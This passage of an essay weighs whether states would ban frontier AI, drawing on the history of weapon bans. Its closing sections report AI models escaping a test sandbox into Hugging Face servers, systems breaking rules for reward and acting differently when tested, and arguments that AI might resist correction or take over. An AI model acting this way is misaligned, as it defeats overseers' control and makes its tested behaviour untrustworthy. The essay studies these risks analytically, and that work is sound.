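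Rules made early in a weapon's life partly avoid this problem, because armies haven't yet had decades to neglect the weapon. Scholars who compared explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers in 2025 concluded that a weapon's usefulness isn't fixed and differs between states.

Britain, for example, refused to ratify the five-year ban on bombing from balloons that governments agreed in 1899. By 1907 it wanted to renew the ban because it feared that other countries would use air power to threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy, which had made more progress in aeronautics, opposed renewal. Britain similarly supported a ban on submarines because it expected them to be useful to others.

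An unplanned effect of the 1868 ban on explosive bullets was that Britain found it harder to defend the expanding bullets it began making in the 1890s. Britain argued that these bullets didn't explode and so didn't break the rule, but it had more trouble answering the charge that they broke the rule's spirit. Other governments supported a separate ban partly because it would hurt Britain most. Britain accepted that ban by 1907 to protect its reputation, even though some of its soldiers still wanted the bullets.

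Expanding bullets are a better counterexample to Royse's rule than he allowed, because the British army had found them useful and the older rule helped shame Britain into giving them up. But the ban covered only use, and only in wars between countries that had joined it. Britain also still had ordinary rifle bullets, so it gave up only an improvement to a weapon.

The campaign against lasers that blind soldiers began in 1986 with a proposal from Sweden and Switzerland. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. To make the danger seem real, the International Committee of the Red Cross compared them to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two lasers that could be used this way, which reduced the indifference. The Pentagon cancelled its research programme that year, and governments adopted the ban on 13 October. It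 had 110 parties by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

The lasers had little military value and resembled a weapon that people already hated, so their case doesn't help us choose between the two explanations. It does show how campaigners can make up for the lack of real victims by comparing a new weapon to an older, hated one. An early rule may be useful later even if it fails. No government adopted the 1923 draft rules on air warfare, but the League of Nations invoked them in the 1930s to condemn bombing in Spain and China, and governments agreed on binding rules for air attacks in 1977.

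### Mines and cluster munitions come back

The treaties against anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) are a harder test because armies were using both weapons. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can, like mines, kill civilians years later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, as the usefulness explanation predicts.

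Some states with capable armed forces did join the treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines. Britain had fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, but in 2008 its prime minister, Gordon Brown, agreed to give up all of them, including types that the defence ministry had wanted to keep. Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, resisted the mine treaty until 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines and bought other equipment to replace them.

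Britain's decision to give up cluster munitions and Finland's decision to give up its mines suggest that moral pressure can make a state give up a weapon its military values. But neither is a clear counterexample to the view that usefulness decides, because Britain had guided weapons and an American ally that kept its cluster munitions, and Finland thought it could replace most of what its mines did.

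Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed how Russia's neighbours judged landmines and cluster munitions. Both armies have relied on minefields, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Later that month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty, citing the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. The three Baltic states had left it by the end of December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

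These withdrawals are strong evidence for Royse's view. Mines were as dangerous to civilians in 2025 as when these countries joined the mine treaty, but the countries had become more afraid of invasion. The stigma had been enough to keep them from using mines while they felt fairly safe. Usefulness doesn't explain everything even here, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty.

### Is inspection the real obstacle?

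States rarely agree to limit weapons of any kind. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is inspection. Two rivals could often save money by agreeing not to arm, and each could prove it was complying by letting the other inspect. But an inspector who searches a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon and its rival can reward it for not doing so. If the rival has to rely on its own intelligence, without inspectors, an agreement is possible only when cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, and with simpler letters, the condition is

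**(s + d(1 − s))R ≥ sG − k**

- *s* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period.
- *d* is the chance that the rival detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded.
- *R* is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for obeying. It comes from the money and damage that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war.
- *G* is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught without it.
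- *k* is the cost of the programme.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose. The cheat loses the reward if its programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the rival detects the programme first. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

Suppose *s* = 0.1, *R* = 10 and *k* = 1, which are again invented numbers. For a powerful weapon with *G* = 60, the right side is 5, so the agreement works only if the rival has at least a 44% chance of detecting the programme. For a weaker weapon with *G* = 15, the right side is 0.5. The left side is 1 even with no chance of detection, so the agreement works without monitoring.

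If intelligence isn't good enough, inspectors can raise *d*. But with more access, the rival also learns more about the other state's defences. Beyond some point, it would gain more by using that knowledge to attack than by keeping the agreement. If catching cheats requires access beyond that point, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, two rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

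In one of their examples, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weakness, while France wouldn't trust limits on Germany without inspections. The naval powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

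The same reasoning helps explain the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Satellites could watch the large radars and launch sites, so neither side had to admit inspectors. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three possible aims of such agreements, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued several at once. Missile defences of that time couldn't stop a large attack, so both countries could do without them, but each feared that the other's might improve. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller arsenals such as the one it expected North Korea to build.

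Coe and Vaynman's theory fits several episodes in the history of the chemical and biological bans, including the American refusal in 2001 to accept biological inspections that might expose secrets. Usefulness still matters in the theory, because *G* measures how much the weapon would help a state that cheats. Rivals need less inspection when the weapon is less useful, which is why the United States could accept a biological treaty with no inspections, while a nuclear ban would need very intrusive ones. Domestic politics matters too. A 2026 book by Vaynman argues, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make agreements between rivals possible.

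### Which version of the claim survives?

A weapon's low usefulness isn't enough to get it banned. Mahan opposed a ban on gas shells even though nobody had them, and two governments that could both do without a weapon may still fail to agree on inspections.

It is harder to say whether low usefulness is necessary. It does not seem to be necessary for states to refrain from using a weapon, because British governments gave up expanding bullets that their army had found useful, and American leaders held back gas in 1945 when it would probably have helped. But the claim that states give up owning a weapon only when it has low usefulness has no clear counterexample. British cluster munitions and Finnish mines come closest, but both countries had substitutes or allies to rely on. Defenders of the claim can nearly always find some substitute after the event, which makes the claim difficult to refute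 and the lack of a clear counterexample weaker evidence for it.

Only the weakest version of the usefulness argument holds up, which is that states are more likely to accept a ban that applies equally to everyone when they believe the weapon adds little to their other weapons. That belief depends partly on moral rules, which can discourage investment in the weapon and encourage substitutes. Moral rejection seems to matter most when a weapon is useful but replaceable, as cluster munitions were for Britain in 2008, and least when a government thinks its survival may depend on the weapon.

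## How useful is frontier AI to armed forces, and could anything replace it?

If states mostly ban weapons that add little to their arsenals, they are unlikely to ban frontier AI for everyone. Armed forces already use it for important work and plan to use it much more. A more basic difference from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is that most of its users have nothing to do with war.

### A technology and not a weapon

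A frontier AI model is a computer program that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. A gas shell has one purpose, but a bank, a hospital and an air force can all use the same AI model. Scharre and Lamberth therefore call AI a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one with uses throughout the economy. They compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, not to the submarine or the blinding laser.

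This makes a total ban hard even to word. Soldiers knew what "no gas" meant, but Scharre and Lamberth think a rule of "no AI" would be like nineteenth-century governments agreeing on "no industrialization". Civilian railways and merchant steamships could carry troops, and ordinary factories could make weapons, so nobody could have said what such a rule covered. Many military uses of AI are just as hard to classify. A program that predicts when an engine will need repair keeps more military aircraft flying, but an airline could use the same program.

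Governments banned particular products of the industrial age, such as gas shells and expanding bullets, without giving up chemistry or engineering. Scharre and Lamberth think governments could likewise ban particular military uses of AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping came close to doing this for nuclear weapons in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Both countries probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine making that decision.

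Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without an operator's approval, are more contested. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) expected states to refuse an early ban, especially because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. Kissinger had resisted giving up toxins for much the same reason.

A ban on the models themselves would also cost a country their civilian benefits. The chemical and biological conventions mostly avoid this problem because they ban weapons by purpose and let companies go on making pesticides and vaccines. The earlier inequality, *H* > *B* + *pL*, leaves civilian losses out. If *V* stands for the civilian benefits that a state would lose, it should accept the ban when

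**H > B + V + pL**

For chemical weapons, *V* was little more than the cost of paperwork and inspections, and the American chemical industry supported the treaty anyway. For frontier AI, *V* would be very large. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, were both preparing potentially record-breaking stock market listings in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A ban would also take AI tools away from scientists and programmers.

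As an invented example, suppose a government expects 20 units of harm from rivals' AI without a ban and 5 from undetected cheating under one, and that AI adds nothing to its own forces. It should accept a ban if *V* is zero but refuse if *V* is 40, even though its army would lose nothing. Royse's rule is based only on a weapon's effectiveness, so it would wrongly predict an easy ban in the second case.

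### Planning, intelligence and targeting

Armed forces were using AI well before the current frontier models. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which trained software to pick out objects in drone video. An American military official told Bloomberg in February 2024 that such software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month.

Armed forces have since used language models for other parts of the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that the Defense Department and other security agencies used the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber operations. A few days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that American commanders had used Claude during air strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

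Before an air strike, officers have to find the target, check it against other intelligence, look for civilians nearby, choose a weapon and fit the attack into the day's flights. AI shortens this work, so the same staff can prepare more strikes, but it doesn't make the bomb more powerful. Nuclear weapons are valuable in a different way, because they let a country threaten destruction that nothing else in its arsenal could cause as quickly.

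Speed can also make targeting worse. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about twenty seconds checking a person marked as a target by a system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed the account. If the report is accurate, the software produced targets faster than people could judge them, and the number of strikes would overstate how much it helped.

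Much of the AI used in combat isn't frontier AI. Some Ukrainian drones carry small image-recognition programs that steer them over the last stretch to the target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A ban on the most capable general-purpose models wouldn't cover these programs, so their success doesn't increase *B* for frontier AI.

None of this shows that frontier AI gives a decisive advantage. Nobody has published a comparison of similar operations with and without it. The strongest user, the United States, was winning quick victories before frontier AI existed, as in the Gulf War of 1991.

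### American and Chinese policy

Both governments nevertheless act as if they expect AI to matter a great deal. In September 2026 the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence", its new official name for AI (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026), and announced a voluntary accord with technology companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That week President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

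China's 2019 defence white paper described a shift towards "intelligent" warfare, in which AI would play a central part. At the Communist Party congress in 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Outsiders know much less about which systems Chinese forces use, so these statements are better evidence of China's aims than of its current capabilities.

Enthusiasm for military AI doesn't show how useful it is. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suspect that armed forces are investing less in AI than much of the talk about a "game-changing" technology implies. They add that the talk could make restraint harder even if it is wrong, because governments act on what they believe about a weapon. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, finds that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once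 it becomes central to military power. AI may not be central yet, but both governments are trying to make it so.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, shows how much the department wants unrestricted use of frontier AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

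Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) recount in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*. No American company had received that label before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

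Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in two courts because the government had issued designations against it under two different laws. Its lawyer argued in court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

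Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude's continued use. Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

A Pentagon spokesman had said that the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, but the department refused to rule them out by contract. A military that won't make that promise to a supplier seems unlikely to promise its rivals much more.

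But the Pentagon was also willing to give up Claude, one of the best models available. It could do so because other American companies sold competing models, and OpenAI almost immediately announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Those alternatives made Claude largely redundant, but a ban on frontier AI would remove them all at once and leave the Pentagon without a comparable replacement.

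The dispute is an imperfect guide to how the United States would treat a treaty. Anthropic's limits would have bound only the American military and left *H*, the harm expected from rivals, unchanged. Hegseth's department also objected to a private company deciding what soldiers may do. It might accept a limit in a treaty that also bound China, even if it wouldn't accept the same limit from a contractor.

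### The weaknesses in encryption

Frontier AI may give armed forces a code-breaking ability that they couldn't get by hiring more people. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A country that could defeat a rival's cryptography might read orders before the rival's commanders did, or send those commanders false ones.

AI models produced three sets of cryptographic results in the second half of 2026, and some early coverage confused them. Anthropic published the first in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and another at the end of November. Two days later, American agencies revealed that AI companies had privately reported further discoveries. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had made these discoveries separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic,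 2026).

| Made public | What the researchers found with AI | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Better attacks on HAWK, a proposed way of signing messages, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher | None |
| 30 November | A theoretical attack on two standards designed to withstand quantum computers | No practical break |
| 2 and 5 December | Weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet; details secret | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |

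The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, responded on 2 December. It urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that the NSA and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the warning to Anthropic's November research. The companies later explained that the warning and the research were unrelated and that the newer standards don't share these weaknesses.

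It is hard for outsiders to judge how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people after a briefing to assume that two of the most common types of encryption were affected (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both could be right, because a weakness makes a code easier to break, but breaking it may still take more work than anyone can do. The people who know the details have had to promise secrecy, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026).

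The NSA responded by telling Americans to replace their old codes, in a public notice that rivals could read too. An intelligence agency that could use such a discovery to read foreign messages would normally want everyone to keep using the old codes. The NSA evidently worried more about others reading American messages than about losing the chance to read foreign ones.

It had good reason to worry, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months and a third laboratory, perhaps in another country, could well do the same. The companies pointed out that labs outside the United States are doing research too. They moved up their plans to replace their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

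An advantage in code-breaking can disappear as soon as the other side changes its codes. It lasts longer against old messages, because the other side cannot re-encrypt copies that have already been stolen. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later.

Attackers and defenders also race to find ordinary software flaws. In June 2026 allied intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and restricted the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. An attacker can use such a model to find a flaw in a network, and the network's owner can use it to find and fix the same flaw first. A state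 that gave up frontier AI would lose a defence against human hackers as well as a means of attack.

### Deterrence and coercion

No AI system yet deters as a nuclear arsenal does. A nuclear threat works because the enemy knows that the weapons exist and roughly what they would do. A secret way into a rival's networks is hard to use as a threat, because if a government reveals enough to be believed, the rival can look for the flaw and repair it. The Soviet biological programme couldn't deter anyone either, because it was secret.

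Some strategists have tried to design an AI version of nuclear deterrence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One proposal is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI because each could attack the other's data centres. In that scheme, though, each side stands to lose its AI, and the deterrent is the ability to wreck computers, which a state could do with saboteurs or missiles.

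AI could still affect deterrence indirectly. It might strengthen conventional forces enough to discourage an invasion, or help a country find the submarines and mobile missiles that its rival relies on for nuclear retaliation. The ability to find them would be enormously valuable to that country and alarming to everyone else, but no government has shown that it can do this.

Cyberattacks have a poor record of coercing governments, even setting aside the problem of secrecy. Hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Engineers restored power within hours, and Ukraine made no concessions. AI might allow larger attacks on many targets at once, but a government that wants to force a rival to hand over territory needs to do damage that the rival can't repair quickly.

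### How long does an advantage last?

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. Leads in AI are much shorter, partly because some developers publish *open-weight models*. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run or adapt the model.

Lamberth and Scharre found in 2023 that open equivalents had appeared 14 months after GPT-3, which writes text, and 15 months after DALL·E, which makes images. The Soviet Union took more than three times as long to match the American atomic bomb.

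Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone, because a government can't destroy every copy of the file the way it can destroy a stock of nerve gas in front of inspectors. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an open model from the American company Meta for intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

Still, comparisons of public models may understate the lead of the countries with the best laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses. The number of computers matters too, because a country that can run a hundred thousand copies of a model can search far more software for flaws than one that can run a thousand.

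A short lead also matters more when progress is fast. If AI's ability at some task doubles every two years, a three-month lead makes the leader about 9% better. If it doubles every six months, the same lead makes the leader about 41% better. These figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why a government might work hard for a lead that its rivals will soon erase. Three months could be enough to find a rival's most serious software flaws, though probably not to rebuild an army around a new way of fighting.

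Lamberth and Scharre expect that limiting a widely available technology would need the consent of many states, so the spread of AI makes any limit harder to agree on. In 2023 they observed that training a leading model took thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, while using a finished one took far less computing power. A few governments might therefore be able to limit the training of new frontier models by controlling the chips, but a limit on military use of existing models would need the cooperation of nearly every country with a modern army.

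### Could older methods do the same work?

People and older software can do most of the planning and intelligence work that armed forces now give to frontier AI, but more slowly. How much the delay matters depends on the enemy's speed. A staff that needs a day to plan an attack is at a serious disadvantage against one that needs an hour, but not against one that also needs a day. Armed forces therefore want frontier AI partly because they fear a rival will have it.

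The part of AI's value that comes from rivals having it belongs in *pL*, not *B*, as with the American chemical weapons kept after 1969. *B* includes only what AI would still add if no rival had it, such as faster targeting against a weaker enemy or finding a flaw that human mathematicians had missed for decades. We can't tell the two apart from the Pentagon's eagerness for AI, because a general who wants AI because China has it would sign the same contract as one who wants it regardless. Only the first, however, might be willing to give it up in a treaty.

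## Could the most advanced AI be something states would give up?

A general who wants AI only because a rival has it might accept a treaty that took it away from both. A government might also accept such a treaty because it expected that nobody could control the next systems. Nixon told the public in 1969 that biological weapons could have uncontrollable consequences, and several researchers now make a similar claim about *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. If they are right, a state that built superintelligence couldn't use it, and its added value, *B*, would be zero or less.

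A ban on superintelligence could leave armies, banks and hospitals with the AI they already use. Governments would be giving up something nobody has yet, as they did when they banned gas shells in 1899.

### Why a superintelligence might serve no state

An AI model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well at its tasks. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody can reliably give a model a chosen goal. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies extreme risks from AI.

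*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that training can go wrong in more than one way. The designers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right behaviour without knowing what produced it and find that the model acts differently once it is in use. Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources and cannot be switched off, so a capable system might resist correction even if it had no hostility towards people.

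Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, draw the most extreme conclusion. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, whichever country built it. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from the case for racing to build superintelligence, which assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that only a very sudden jump in ability would be decisive, because rivals could steal or copy a technology that improved gradually, or attack the project in time. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argue that a sudden jump would leave little time to adapt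 the methods of control, and that a race would draw people and money away from that work. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces could also defeat its owner's, so the danger to the state that builds it grows with its apparent military value.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a gradual lead couldn't be decisive. Rivals might notice such a lead and still be too slow, or too afraid of war, to stop it.

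A government that accepts the danger may still want to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it races. If both countries held back, neither would face those risks.

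Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the argument works only with the order given here.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *c*, it can expect 10*c* from holding back and 1 + *c* from racing, so it should hold back if *c* is more than one-ninth, or about 11%.

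Inspectors wouldn't have to be very good to provide that much confidence. But the result depends heavily on how little a lone racer gains. If the lone racer's payoff were 9 instead of 2, because winning looked almost as good as mutual restraint, each state would have to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

### Proposals for an equal ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Unlike the chemical and biological weapons conventions, which have no end date, this ban would end once its conditions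 were met.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the Institute's polling didn't want anyone to develop superintelligence before it was demonstrably safe. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Institute. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a reply arguing that a US-only moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a ban that also binds China.

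Researchers had started drafting such treaties earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The more detailed MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training with 10²² to 10²⁴. Existing models would remain legal, but the limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit.

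A fixed limit would also allow more capable models over time. Each year, developers have needed only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same ability. At that rate, a model trained at the limit in five years would match one trained today with about 240 times as many operations. The draft therefore also bans research on better training methods. Intelligence agencies would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues think is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

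Members would also have to find the world's existing AI chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 leading chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep them where inspectors could see how they were used.

Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be easier for superintelligence than for military AI in general. They draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't already spread through the armed forces and the economy. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no army or company would yet depend on its product.

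But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The MIRI draft therefore gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first, and they might learn things that the data centre owner's armed forces want to hide. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five earlier agreements and suggested that governments would accept more openness about AI if they thought the risk was greater.

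Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their proposed treaty, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

### What governments say about losing control

Chinese publications close to the leadership have begun to describe the danger in similar terms. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which it rapidly improves itself.

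The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the language as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

Qing Yuan's essay asks for safety "red lines" and continued human control, but also for room for companies to experiment. It doesn't propose a ban or even a slowdown, and it suggests starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief. In July, the journal's website had published a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which treated loss of control as a real risk but insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer.

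American policy is similarly mixed. On 19 November, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails".

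In 1969 most of Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were dangerous and of little use. Officials in Washington and Beijing now worry about losing control of AI, but they also expect it to be extremely useful, so there is a much weaker basis for a ban.

China may still have less to give up than American officials assume. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they cite research that traces the idea of such a race mostly to Americans. A government that isn't seeking superintelligence could accept a ban without losing much. But China might change its mind if it came to believe that the United States was racing.

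### How far does the comparison with germs go?

In 1969, Nixon's advisers privately objected to biological weapons mainly because they were too slow. That objection doesn't apply to AI, which armed forces want largely for its speed. Anyone who expects governments to give up superintelligence as they gave up biological weapons is therefore relying on Nixon's public warning, which fits AI better but counted for less in the decision.

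The evidence about superintelligence is also weaker than it was for biological weapons. By 1969 American scientists had tested biological weapons for years and could estimate how large an area a given amount would infect. Nobody can test a superintelligence this way, because none exists and a failed trial might be impossible to reverse, so researchers have to judge from less capable systems.

Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems, in pursuit of a reward, knowingly broke rules meant to restrain them. Frontier models can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use.

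In one such incident, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. Zhong Yan recounts that the researchers had loosened some safety limits but forbidden direct internet access. The models broke out of their isolated test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently because the test material might be there.

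The incident shows that developers can't always keep current models within the limits they set, but not that a more capable model would be uncontrollable. People found out what had happened and could respond, and the models were still pursuing the task they had been given. An officer might conclude that the controls needed repair, as an army would after a missile test went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that repairs are possible only while the system is weaker than the people repairing it.

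Experts disagree widely about the risk. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction, although at least 38% of the researchers in a large survey put the chance of a disaster on that scale at 10% or more. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. James Fearon, a political scientist, asks how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely.

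The most useful AI may be the one just short of the point where people lose control. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models adds the same amount to a country's power, and that people lose control somewhere between the sixth generation and the tenth. A safe limit would have to stop at the fifth. If the danger began only at the tenth, the treaty's members would have given up four generations of usable AI. Scher and colleagues recommend a cautious limit because nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, but a defence ministry would see the same uncertainty as a reason to go one generation further.

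Biological weapons were also easier to replace than a controllable superintelligence would be. The United States could already threaten cities with nuclear weapons, but no existing weapon could do the research, code-breaking and planning that such a system might do. Today's AI could do part of that work. The MIRI draft also makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Nuclear weapons could still make a ban safer. If submarines and mobile missiles remain hard to find, a nuclear-armed state could survive a rival's secret superintelligence, and *L*, the loss from undetected cheating, would be limited. Fearon expects countermeasures to protect these forces even against superintelligence. Others fear that a superintelligence could locate them or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either could leave a state that obeyed the ban defenceless.

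Finally, the United States could eliminate the dangers of its own biological weapons by destroying them, whatever other countries did. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, including states that had refused to build one. A state therefore has much less reason to give up superintelligence on its own, and a common ban is much more valuable.

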